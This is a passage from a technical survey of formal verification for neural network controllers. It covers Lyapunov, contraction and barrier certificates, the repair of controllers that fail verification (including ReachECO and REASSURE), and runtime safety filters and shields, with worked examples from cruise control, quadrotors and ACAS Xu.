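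*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on boxes of states as well as on individual counterexamples. Its method, CT-BaB, uses linear bound propagation to compute an upper bound on how much any state in a box could violate the condition, and adjusts both networks to lower that bound. After each pass through the data, it halves every box whose bound is still above zero, along the side that gives the lowest loss, so the boxes become small only where the condition is hard to prove.

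The table compares CT-BaB with the best earlier method, where results exist for both. The fourth column gives the volume of the verified level set relative to the earlier method's. Times in brackets are for the earlier method.

| System | State variables | Share of box verified | Relative volume | Verification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 2.1 times | 1.8 s (33 s) | 1.7 min |
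| Path tracking, tight steering limit | 2 | 39% | 1.3 times | 3.6 s (34 s) | 15 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8% | – | 2.7 s | 49 min |
| Planar take-off and landing | 6 | 0.9% | – | 16 s | 1 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.0% | 16 times | 49 s (1.1 h) | 1.5 h |
| Planar quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 0.1% | 164 times | 0.8 h (8.9 h) | 2 h |

Geometry partly explains the falling shares. A ball that touches every side of a box fills 79 percent of it in two dimensions, 8 percent in six and 1.6 percent in eight. The amount of computation also grows quickly. In the last problem, the controller has to estimate its state from measurements, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables. Training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20 million. By then, the bounds proved the condition on 94 percent of them, and α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion boxes to complete the proof. When α,β-CROWN started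 from the original box instead of the training boxes, it did not finish in 12 hours.

### Contraction

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one fixed state, but a drone usually has to follow a moving target. For this, a contraction certificate proves that any two trajectories approach each other. If one of them is the planned flight, the drone converges to it. The guarantee has the form

d(x(t), x̃(t)) ≤ e^{−ct} · d(x(0), x̃(0)),

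where x and x̃ are the two trajectories, c is the contraction rate and d is a distance. The distance comes from a metric, a matrix M(x) that weights small differences between states and can vary from place to place. Let J be the matrix that describes how the state's rate of change responds to small changes in the state. The certificate requires that

MJ + JᵀM + M′ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region, where M′ is the rate of change of M along the motion. In one dimension with M = 1, this reduces to J ≤ −c. The system x′ = −0.5x satisfies it with c = 0.5.

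*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a controller and a metric together for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Bound propagation gives an interval for each of the 100 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix. Checking every combination of extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, tests. A theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

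The way the condition is written also affects the bounds. In a one-dimensional example, the usual form gave the interval [−5.75, 1.5], which does not rule out a positive value. An equivalent form with fewer repeated terms gave [−5, 0], which rules out positive values. Harapanahalli and colleagues use the second form for the quadrotor.

Training and certification together took 644 s on a desktop computer. The certified region covers positions within 10 m of the center in each direction, speeds up to 5 m/s in each direction, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. The certified rate is c = 0.1 per second, so the distance halves about every 7 s.

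However, Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the region is invariant, and some simulated flights left it before returning. The guarantee applies only if the drone starts close enough to the planned flight that the shortest path between them, measured by the metric, stays inside the region.

The paper's simple bound on that starting distance is very restrictive here. The planned flight can be at most 0.39 radians (22.5 degrees) from the limits on roll and pitch. The metric may weight some differences up to 50 times as heavily as others, which reduces the permitted starting error by a factor of √50, to about 0.055. For an error in position alone, that is 5.5 cm in a region 20 m across. The true limit may be larger, but finding it requires computing shortest paths under the learned metric. The method also places no limits on the control inputs, so the controller could command a faster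 rotation than the motors can deliver.

### Certificates from measured data

Every proof so far has assumed known equations of motion. Hu and colleagues assume instead that an engineer knows which terms may appear in the equations, such as x₁x₃ or sin x₂, but not their coefficients. They measure the state, the action and the rate of change at many moments and solve for the coefficients. If the engineer lists unnecessary terms, their coefficients come out as zero.

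They tested this on two simulated systems with three state variables each. They used 300 measurements for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and 50 for an iron ball held in the air by an electromagnet. The ball should stay 7 mm from the magnet, and the region they checked extends 1.5 mm to either side of that position. The controller's final layer keeps the voltage within its limits for every possible input, so the verifier does not have to check those limits.

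If the measurements are noisy, many sets of coefficients fit the data. Hu and colleagues then add terms to the Lyapunov condition to allow for every set consistent with a known bound on the noise. A certificate that satisfies this stricter condition covers all of these sets, including the true one. However, the proof does not cover the real magnet if its dynamics include a term that is not on the list.

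### Conditions from a proof about the plant

For well-studied plants, engineers may already know which actions are safe. Teuber and colleagues use this knowledge instead of a learned certificate. They start with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state and leaves the choice among them open. For the car, the envelope always permits full braking and permits gentler actions when the gap is large enough.

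The method has four steps:

1. Describe the envelope and the plant in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that mix computation with continuous motion.
2. Prove that every controller that stays within the envelope keeps the gap positive. The logic has a symbol for repeating the control loop any number of times, so the proof has no time limit. It relies on an invariant set.
3. Turn the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the network's output.
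4. Prove with a network verifier that the output satisfies this formula for every state in the invariant set.

The paper's theorem then extends the safety proof from the envelope to the network. The fourth step covers only a single pass through the network, because the second step already accounts for the motion.

For the car with 5 m/s² brakes and a control period of 0.1 s, the formula could permit a deceleration a if

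p − 0.1v + 0.005a > (v − 0.1a)²/10.

The left side is the gap after one period, and the right side is the distance the car would then need to stop. With a gap of 41 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the network must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more, so a specification that only requires it to brake would be too weak.

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't directly handle the square in this formula. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curved boundary with straight pieces, run an ordinary verifier, and check any counterexample region against the exact formula. For cruise control, their tool took between 47 and 300 s.

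They also applied it to VerticalCAS, using an existing proof about collision avoidance. The networks have 270 neurons each, and the analysis covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft. They examined eight previous advisories. The tool proved the networks safe for two of them, "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. It found violations for the other six and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list all the regions where they occur. In one encounter, the network reversed an earlier advisory to climb and issued one to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision 6 s later.

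The two proofs do not cover clear-of-conflict advisories or intruders that climb or descend. The researchers found violations with such intruders even after the two advisories that the proofs cover.

### Certificates compared with reachability

The clearest advantage of a certificate is that its guarantee holds over an unlimited time horizon. Verifying it also requires checking only one step, so errors cannot build up as they do in reachability analysis.

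In return, the check has to succeed at every state in the region, including states the system would never reach from its actual starting set. This is why certificates are so hard to check for systems with many state variables. CORA could handle the competition's quadrotor, which has 12, because it had to follow only the states reachable from one starting set. The largest Lyapunov certificate in the CT-BaB experiments is for a system with eight.

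Like reachability analysis, a certificate check can reject a safe controller, because the bounds may be too loose or the certificate function may have the wrong shape. The envelope method can also reject a safe network because it does something safe that the envelope forbids.

Reachability analysis can directly check whether a drone reaches a certain height within 5 s, while a barrier function would not show that the drone ever gets there. For cruise control on a trip of unknown length, a certificate such as a barrier function is the better fit, and the same function can also be used during operation to correct unsafe actions.

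### When no certificate is found

A failed search does not show that the controller is unsafe. Consider the system

x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 2y_k, y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k.

The system converges to zero from every starting state. But a step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) raises V = x² + y² from 1 to 4.25, so a verifier would correctly reject this function. V = x² + 16y² falls from 16 to 8 on the same step and also decreases from every other nonzero state. The counterexample rules out V = x² + y² as a certificate but does not show a fault in the system.

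For a controller that acts in discrete steps, a barrier function always exists if the closed loop is safe. Let h be 1 on every state the system can reach and −1 on all others. Every unsafe state then has a negative value, and every step from a reachable state leads to another state where h = 1. But writing down this function requires the exact reachable set, which is unknown. Since Schilling and Zimmermann showed that no algorithm can decide safety for every such loop, no search can always find either a certificate or a run that reaches an unsafe state.

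Success in certifying a controller for the planar take-off and landing problem depends heavily on the method. A group reported a certified controller in 2023, but other researchers later found an error in the implementation, and the training no longer worked once they corrected it. CT-BaB then trained a new controller and certificate in an hour, and α,β-CROWN verified them in 16 s.

When verification fails, Shi and colleagues suggest further training, but warn that a system with too many state variables may still not be verifiable. An engineer can also try a smaller region or a different kind of function. If the failures are real, a complete list of the regions where they occur, like the one for VerticalCAS, shows where the controller needs retraining or a fallback.

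## Repairing and retraining a controller that fails verification

Once a verifier has found real failures, an engineer can change the controller to remove them. The repair should leave the rest of the controller's behavior unchanged. The repaired controller also needs a new proof, because a change that removes one failure can cause another.

### Repairing a model or its data

Early work on repair dealt with probabilistic models rather than neural networks. In *Model repair for probabilistic systems*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011) take a system that breaks a probabilistic rule and look for the smallest change that makes the rule hold. They change only the probabilities an engineer can control.

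In *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues apply this idea to a car that comes up behind a slower one. Their model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to another. Its seven states include moving to the left lane and staying in lane at reduced speed, and they estimated the probabilities from simulated drives. One rule required the car to eventually slow down with a probability above 0.8, but in the learned model the probability was only 0.18.

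To repair the model, they introduced two adjustments, p and q, that shift some of the probabilities. A model checker, a program that tests such rules, turned the requirement into an ordinary inequality:

0.1817 + 1.67p + 0.98q − 2pq > 0.8.

The smallest repair, measured by p² + q², is p = 0.361 and q = 0.060. Changing p alone would require p = 0.370, a slightly larger repair by the same measure. The repair cannot add or remove moves between states, and every probability must stay between 0 and 1.

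Sometimes no such repair exists. For example, no permitted values of p and q satisfied the rule that the car should reduce its speed with a probability below 0.1. The researchers then used data repair, which removes as little of the training data as possible so that a model trained on the rest satisfies the rule. This worked, probably because removing data can change all the learned probabilities, not just the ones that p and q control.

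*Model, Data and Reward Repair*, by Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, adds a method for models that also have actions and rewards. The method multiplies the probability of any path that breaks a rule by e^{−λ} and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. It then estimates the reward function that would produce the new probabilities. With λ = 5, the probability of a forbidden path drops from 0.1 to about 0.0007. The probability reaches zero only as λ goes to infinity, so for any finite λ this is a soft constraint. The paper's procedure tries model or reward repair first, then data repair if that fails. If data repair also fails, the procedure reports that it cannot satisfy the rule.

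These methods rely on a formula that connects the adjustable probabilities to the rule. No comparable formula links a neural network's thousands of weights to the safety of the closed loop.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The simplest way to repair a neural network is to add the counterexamples to its training data, labeled with safe actions, and continue training. The engineer alternates between training and verification until the verifier finds no more failures. Methods that train a controller and its certificate together use the same kind of loop.

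Retraining can cause new failures because the same weights determine the action in many different states. Suppose a controller has one input and two weights, u = wx + b, and its action must be at least 1 at x = 1 and at most 1.5 at x = 2. With w = 0.7 and b = 0, it outputs 0.7 and 1.4, so it fails at x = 1. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared weight changes, adds 0.15 to both weights. This raises the output at x = 1 to 1, but also raises the output at x = 2 to 1.85, which is too high. Correcting the second failure in the same way lowers the output at x = 1 to 0.79, which is again too low.

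If training keeps alternating in this way, the weights approach w = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which satisfy both requirements. They never exactly reach these values because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. Training on both inputs at once, with a small tolerance, would solve this problem. But a real controller has infinitely many inputs, and each new verification can reveal failures that were not in the data. Kresse and colleagues cite a 2023 result that retraining on counterexamples is not guaranteed to terminate.

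Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the damage from fine-tuning an ACAS Xu network, which means continuing its training on a small new dataset. The network violated property 8, the error that Katz and colleagues had planned to correct by retraining. It gave the wrong advisory at 3 points in the new dataset before fine-tuning, and at 181 after 78 minutes, when Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped the training. By then it was also wrong at 650 of 5,466 other test points where it had been right before.

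The outcome also depends on the training settings. In another experiment, fine-tuning a classifier of handwritten digits to recognize digits in fog reduced its accuracy on clear digits by 56 percentage points with one learning rate, but by only 8 with a lower one. Mixing in the original training data can limit such drops, but that data may be private or lost.

### The smallest change to the weights

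Another approach treats repair as a constraint problem with the weights as the unknowns. In 2020, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues used a network verifier to look for the smallest change to the weights that corrects a network's output at chosen inputs (*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*).

This is easy for the last layer if it has no activation function. For a fixed input, the earlier layers' outputs are fixed, so the network's output is a linear function of the last layer's weights. Linear programming can find the smallest change to those weights that meets all the requirements together. For u = wx + b, it directly gives w = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

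Changing a weight in an earlier layer can switch later neurons between active and inactive, so the solver has to consider combinations of cases, as a verifier does. The problem is NP-hard even for a single layer. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the 2020 method repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network in a few days. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) describes a tool that spreads the change over several layers. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) reports a related method that adjusts weights with a general-purpose constraint solver.

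### Repair by linear programming

Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to use linear programming for any layer. One of their examples is a small network which, for x ≥ 0, computes

y = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

The neuron on the right becomes active at x = 1. If a repair changes its weight on x from 1 to 2, the neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1) and becomes active at x = 0.5. The problem is hard because one weight controls both the slope of the output and the point where the slope changes.

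Their solution is to run two copies of the network. One copy stays as it was and determines which neurons are active. The other computes the output, and the repair changes only this copy. If c₁ and c₂ are the weights on x in its two neurons, the output is

y = −c₁x for x up to 1, and y = −c₁x + c₂x − 1 above 1.

For any fixed x, this is linear in c₁ and c₂. Suppose y must be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The original weights, c₁ = c₂ = 1, give −0.5 and −1. The solution with the smallest total change is c₁ = 1.6 and c₂ = 2.13, which gives −0.8 and −0.2.

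However, the repaired output jumps at x = 1, from −1.6 just below it to about −0.47 just above it. An ordinary ReLU network cannot jump like this. In a controller, such a jump would mean an abrupt change in braking or steering.

The same method can repair the controller over a range of inputs. Suppose y must be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The output is a straight line on each side of x = 1, so checking the ends of the two lines is enough. Lowering c₁ to 0.8 gives −0.4 at x = 0.5, −0.8 at x = 1 and −0.7 at x = 1.5, so the requirement holds everywhere in the range.

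The method either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer or proves that no change to that layer works. Repairing the network over a range of inputs requires a list of all the pieces of that range on which the network is linear. For networks the size of ACAS Xu, existing programs could compute this list only for lines and planes, but property 8 covers a five-dimensional box. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices through the box.

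The repair took 21 s. The new network satisfied property 8 everywhere on the ten slices and was still right at all 5,466 points where the old one had been right. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices. It still violates property 8 at the other 290, so the proof covers the slices but not the whole box.

Even the smallest change in the weights can change the network's behavior on other inputs. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on 752 pictures that it often got wrong, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on the same 752 pictures lowered that accuracy by 13 to 15 points.

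### Local patches

An engineer can repair a controller without changing its weights by adding a patch, a small extra network that changes the output only in a chosen region. Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li take this approach with REASSURE in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021).

For a single input x, a patch for the region from 1 to 2 can be built from ReLUs:

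s(x) = max(0, g(x − 1) + g(2 − x) − 1), where g(z) = max(0, γz + 1) − max(0, γz).

The function s is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/γ on either side. Adding 0.3·s(x) to the network's output raises it by 0.3 in the region and leaves it unchanged beyond that distance. A larger γ keeps the patch closer to the region but makes the output change more steeply at the region's edges.

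Fu and Li prove that the repaired network satisfies its specification and that, if γ is large enough, the patch does not make any correct region incorrect. A later patch cannot undo an earlier one. These guarantees cover the network's outputs but not the motion of the plant.

A network may perform worse in the region that was patched. In a comparison of several repair methods in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), REASSURE satisfied the constraints in the repaired regions, but the network performed significantly worse there. REASSURE also could not handle if-then-else constraints. Retraining and fine-tuning could handle them, but corrected almost 30 percent fewer failures than with other constraints. The paper's own method changes the weights of a layer and guarantees the result only for the samples it repaired.

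### Repairing the closed loop

All these network repairs require knowing which outputs are correct. This can be hard for a controller because, as with the coasting car, the mistake may have happened many control periods before the failure, at a state that looked safe.

Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO to find such mistakes by combining repair with reachability analysis. They named it after engineering change orders, small modifications to a finished circuit design. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of boxes, called cells, and take the same action everywhere in a cell.

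The controllers in the experiments are Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which are digital circuits that can be trained much like neural networks. The circuit compares each input with a list of thresholds. The results of these comparisons determine the cell and pass through layers of small lookup tables, each with six binary inputs. The circuit then counts the ones in the output, and a final table converts the count into an action. Since the action in each cell is known exactly, a verifier does not have to bound a network's outputs. Over-approximation comes only from the motion of the plant and from putting boxes around the results.

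ReachECO repeats the following steps:

1. **Compute forward.** Find the boxes of states that the system can reach after each control period. A box fails if the motion that follows could enter the unsafe set or end in a state already known to be losing.
2. **Try other actions.** For each failing box, look for an action that keeps the system safe for one period.
3. **Go back if necessary.** If there is none, return to the box one period earlier and look for a way to stay safe for one period longer. Every box that the new action could lead to must also have a safe action, and so on to the end.
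4. **Combine the repairs.** Choose one action for each cell so that all the repairs work together, while staying close to the original controller.
5. **Continue forward.** Start again from the earliest period that the changes could affect.

The process ends when the verified time reaches a chosen limit. It ends earlier if all the states reachable after the next period are already in the current set, in which case the controller is safe for unlimited time.

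Suppose the car with 5 m/s² brakes starts 41 m behind, closing at 20 m/s, and always coasts. This example follows one starting state instead of a box, and the program counts only a crash as unsafe. The gap shrinks by 2 m per period. The first failure occurs when the gap is 1 m, where even full braking leads to a crash within the period. The program then goes back one period at a time until it finds a way to avoid the crash, which first happens when the gap is 13 m. Full braking from there keeps the gap positive for the required seven periods.

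But 13 m is far less than the 40 m the car needs to stop, so it crashes in the eighth period instead. The forward computation finds this new failure, and the search goes back further until it reaches the start, where the gap is 41 m and full braking prevents the collision.

ReachECO can shorten this search by recording losing states as it finds them. A box is also losing if every available action from it leads to losing states. If the program had the whole losing set from the start, it would immediately reject coasting at 41 m.

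### Conflicts between repairs

Two repairs can require different actions in the same cell. For example, one might need a robot to steer left and the other might need it to steer right. ReachECO therefore keeps every safe alternative it finds for each failure, and a constraint solver looks for a combination that assigns exactly one action to each cell. The solver spends at most 60 s searching for the combination closest to the original controller, and ReachECO uses the best one found by then.

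If no combination works, ReachECO goes further back in time for some of the conflicting repairs, where it may find actions that do not conflict. It returns "unknown" only if it cannot find a safe course from the starting set, or if the repairs that reach back to the start contradict each other.

The final repair is a patch of the form

π′(x) = π(x) + Σ g_r(x) · Δ_r,

where g_r is 1 in the repaired cell r and 0 everywhere else, and Δ_r is the correction for that cell. The correction applies to the circuit's count of ones, before the final table turns it into an action. Because the cells do not overlap, at most one correction applies at a time. Unlike a REASSURE patch, it has no sloping edges, so the controller is exactly the same outside the repaired cells. The patch runs in parallel with the original circuit and does not delay the action.

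### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the method.

**Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, no path from the starting set enters the unsafe set during the verified time, provided the computed sets contain every possible motion of the plant. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal.

ReachECO always finishes if the numbers of cells, available actions and control periods are finite, and if the constraint solver always finds a solution when there is one. This is mainly because each repair rules out the controller that failed, and there are only finitely many controllers. The same argument doesn't apply to retraining, because the weights can keep changing without ever repeating.

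**Completeness.** If the search considers every possible action and some controller with the same cells would pass the verifier's check, ReachECO returns a certified controller, though not necessarily the same one. ReachECO may miss a safe controller that the verifier cannot prove safe, because the check uses over-approximated sets.

Trying every action is usually too slow, and Kresse and colleagues call this version "largely aspirational". In practice, the search tries a shorter list of actions. They prove the weaker result that the method succeeds if this list includes the actions of some controller that would pass the check.

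### Results on cruise control

The main test used the five cruise controllers that collided in 12 to 33 percent of simulated runs. The starting set covered gaps of up to 100 m and about 96 percent of the states from which braking could still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because the controllers no longer lost points for collisions.

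The table compares ReachECO with other methods. Actions range from −1 to 1. BBReach is a reachability tool for controllers with cells, and NCubeV is the verifier of Teuber and colleagues. The times include verification only for the certified controllers.

| Method | Losing set given | Time | States where the action changed | Average change | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 | Yes |
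| BBReach and fine-tuning | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 | Yes |
| NCubeV and fine-tuning | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 | Yes |
| NCubeV and REASSURE | Yes | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 | No |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 | Yes |
| STLGym | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 | No |

Both fine-tuning loops ended with a certified controller, though no theorem guarantees that they will. Both trained on the failures together with 100,000 safe examples of the original controller's behavior, but BBReach with fine-tuning still changed the controller's action almost everywhere.

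The comparison with NCubeV and fine-tuning is less clear. That method changed the action in almost six times as many states as ReachECO, but the average change was the same. Any change above one millionth was counted, so many of the changes must have been small. ReachECO made fewer but larger changes. Making fewer changes is an advantage if engineers have already tested the original controller, because their results still apply wherever the action is exactly the same.

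REASSURE changed the least, but NCubeV does not support the patched network's design and so could not certify the result. REASSURE also started from a different kind of controller, an ordinary ReLU network that crashed in 12.7 percent of runs and so needed less repair than most of the circuit controllers. The patch added 2,350 numbers to the network, while ReachECO added an average of 129 lookup tables to circuits that already had about 1,270.

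STLGym, a retraining method that does not need the losing set, rewards the controller according to the smallest gap so far in the run. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers with it for another 200,000 steps and started a tenth of the runs close to the losing set. They tested each controller at ten points during training, and every version crashed in some of the runs that started near the losing set. The reward also fell substantially in some cases.

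ReachECO ran much faster with more information about the losing set. For gaps of up to 30 m, it took an average of 163 s when it started with only the unsafe set and did not record losing states. Recording them reduced the average to 29 s. Starting with a partial losing set computed in advance reduced it to 11 s, and starting with the exact set reduced it to 3 s.

For gaps of up to 100 m, the program had to look at least 11 periods ahead. Without the exact losing set, it could not do this while trying 11 actions at each step. It succeeded in 19 s when it tried only full braking. This shortcut works because full braking is always the safest action in this problem, whereas a car that can also steer has no single safest action.

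### Docking and steering past obstacles

Kresse and colleagues also tested ReachECO on the spacecraft-docking problem, which no tool in the 2025 competition had solved for the full starting set. They trained three circuit controllers of their own and used a larger starting set. The proof had to cover the spacecraft's motion until it docked, which took more than 850 one-second control periods.

One controller needed no changes and passed after 23 minutes. Another had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but needed changes in five cells before the proof succeeded. The third broke the speed limit in 24 percent of runs from the starting set. ReachECO repaired it in 65 minutes by changing 3,309 of roughly 700 million cells.

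These proofs apply to different controllers, so they do not solve the competition's problem, but they do show the value of knowing which states the system can reach. A simpler patch that corrects every cell from which one step could break the speed limit would have added at least 87,000 lookup tables to each controller, whereas ReachECO added 50, 0 and about 6,400 to the three controllers.

The remaining test, Car2D, used the car that drove safely in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification at the third control step. The car had to steer past two obstacles. ReachECO repaired its controller in 42 s by changing 39 of 40,000 cells. It found 1,358 repairs with a lookahead of one period, 88 with two periods and 7 with three.

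The simulated runs almost never entered some of the repaired cells, so it is unclear whether the car had rare failures there. If it had none, the repair was needed only for the proof. Changing so few cells is a minor drawback either way.

### Limits of the method

ReachECO works only for controllers that take one fixed action in each cell. An ordinary neural network does not have such cells, so an engineer would first have to train a new controller of a suitable type. Kresse and colleagues report that circuit controllers have matched ordinary networks on some difficult control tasks, including a simulated humanoid robot, but ReachECO has not repaired a controller for a system that complex.

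The systems in the three tests have only two or four state variables. With 162 intervals per variable, as in the docking problem, the state space of a quadrotor with 12 variables would have about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. ReachECO does not have to visit them all, but the forward computation and the search for repairs become harder. Kresse and colleagues also had to write a separate program for each plant to calculate its motion between readings.

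### When to retrain and when to patch

Before changing the controller, an engineer should check whether the failure is real. If the verifier reports "unknown" without a counterexample, a more precise analysis may succeed. The specification could also be wrong, as with property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks.

A patch is the better choice when failures are confined to a small part of the state space and engineers know the safe action there or can find it by search. It preserves the rest of the controller, including behavior they have already tested. The failure rate alone is a poor guide to this choice. Some of the cruise controllers crashed in a third of their runs, yet most of the necessary changes were close to the edge of the losing set.

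Retraining makes more sense than repair when the controller performs badly in many situations or when its task has changed. It may also be the only option if the system has too many variables for the repair methods. The training data should include the original safe behavior as well as the failures. The engineer should also limit the number of rounds, since the cycle of retraining and verification may never end.

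The two can also be combined. Retraining can remove the common failures, and a patch can then correct the few that remain.

A patched controller can be safe and still drive badly. If the network coasts toward the car ahead and the patch brakes only at the edge of the losing set, passengers will feel a sudden hard stop. Retraining could teach the controller to slow down earlier, but the retrained controller would need a new safety proof.

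## Correcting unsafe actions during operation

It may be infeasible to prove a large network safe, even after retraining. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and put a small trusted component between it and the machine. This guard checks each action the network outputs and replaces the unsafe ones. The safety proof then needs to cover only the guard and the machine, however large the network is.

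### Barrier-function filters

A safety filter is a guard that chooses the permitted action closest to the network's proposal. One common type uses a barrier function h and permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h and α, like γ in the step-by-step condition, sets how fast the margin may shrink.

For the car with 5 m/s² brakes, h = p − v²/10 changes at the rate −v(1 − a/5) under a deceleration a, so the condition becomes

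a ≥ 5(1 − αh/v).

Suppose the gap is 60 m, the closing speed is 20 m/s and α = 0.5. Then h = 60 − 40 = 20, and the condition lets h fall by at most 10 m per second. If the car held its speed, h would fall by 20 m per second, so the filter requires a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s². It replaces a proposal to hold speed with braking at 2.5 m/s² and leaves a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged.

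At h = 0, the formula requires full braking (a ≥ 5) at any closing speed. The brakes can deliver this, so there is always an action the filter permits. α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 20 m/s, the filter starts to require braking at a gap of 80 m with α = 0.5, and at 60 m with α = 1.

A digital filter checks the condition only once per control period. That is enough for this car because the closing speed drops during braking and h falls more and more slowly. With α = 0.5, h loses at most 5 percent of its value in 0.1 s. In other systems, h can fall further between checks than the condition allows. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that, for a simple robot model, h may then drop slightly below zero, by an amount that approaches zero as the control period gets shorter.

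When an action has several components, the filter changes them only as much as safety requires. For example, with α = 0.5, a robot that controls its velocity directly and has 1 m of clearance to an obstacle ahead may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the network proposes moving at 2 m/s forward and 1 m/s to the left, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

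For a single constraint of this kind, a formula gives the closest permitted action. With several constraints, the filter usually solves a quadratic program, which minimizes the squared change to the action subject to linear inequalities. That program may have no solution. For example, the car ahead may require hard braking while a car close behind makes hard braking unsafe. The robot filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, so it always returns an action. However, the constraint is then soft, and the evidence for safety comes from measured runs.

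### Output layers that enforce constraints

Engineers can also build the correction into the network as its last layer. In 2018, *Safe exploration in continuous action spaces*, by Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, introduced a safety layer that made the smallest change to the action needed to satisfy a constraint on the next state. The layer predicted that state with a linear approximation learned from data, so an error in the approximation could let an unsafe action through. It also predicted only one step ahead, which is too late for a car that needs 40 m to stop.

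A barrier function solves the problem of looking ahead, because its condition keeps the system away from the losing set. For the braking car, the layer is a single extra ReLU. If the network proposes a deceleration u, the layer outputs

u + max(0, 5(1 − αh/v) − u),

which is the larger of the proposed and the required deceleration. Training can adjust the weights through this formula as it does through any other layer.

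Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend the idea to several constraints of the form b_low ≤ Au ≤ b_high, where A and both limits may depend on the state. Their layer outputs

u + A⁺[max(0, b_low − Au) − max(0, Au − b_high)].

The pseudoinverse A⁺ converts the required change in Au into a change in u. The layer moves the value of each violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the other values unchanged. It computes the corrected action without solving an optimization program, though the result is not always the closest permitted action. Min and Azizan also prove that networks with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints.

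The formula works only if some action satisfies all the constraints and A has no more rows than the action has components. In Min and Azizan's control test, a vehicle steers past two elliptical obstacles, each of which adds one row to A. The vehicle has only two control inputs, so the formula could not handle a third obstacle at the same time. The table shows their results. A lower cost is better.

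| Method | Cost | Largest accumulated violation | Computation time in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without constraints | 422 | 158 | 0.2 ms |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 7 | 0.2 ms |
| Fixed controller with a barrier filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet's much lower cost compared with the filter is probably due to training. The HardNet network was trained to steer with the layer in place, whereas the filter corrected a controller designed without accounting for obstacles.

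Newer layers also learn their level of caution. In principle, any positive α keeps the car safe if it is not too large for the control period, so a network can set a different value in each state. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, train the controller and these settings together, because filters with fixed, hand-tuned ones are often too conservative. In *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026), a network that steers several robots past each other outputs both the proposed actions and the values of α, and its last layer is a quadratic program.

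### Shields computed in advance

A shield is a guard that takes its permitted actions from a discrete model of the plant. For the car, an engineer could divide the gap into steps of 1 m and the closing speed into steps of 1 m/s, and allow five levels of braking. With gaps up to 100 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, this gives 3,000 cells and 15,000 combinations of cell and action. A program then computes the shield in three steps:

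1. For each combination, list every cell that the car could be in after one control period.
2. Mark all cells that contain a crash as losing. Then mark every cell in which each action could lead to a losing cell, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. In each remaining cell, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a losing cell.

During operation, the shield only has to look up the current cell. It can remove the forbidden actions before the network selects an action, or replace a forbidden selection afterward. Engineers can also write the rule in temporal logic, so a shield can enforce requirements about the order of events.

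The cells make the shield more cautious than necessary. A car 41 m behind at 20 m/s can still stop, but it shares a cell with cars closing at almost 21 m/s, which need about 44 m to stop, so the shield has to treat the whole cell as losing. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in Sun and Shoukry's method.

### Keeping a backup plan

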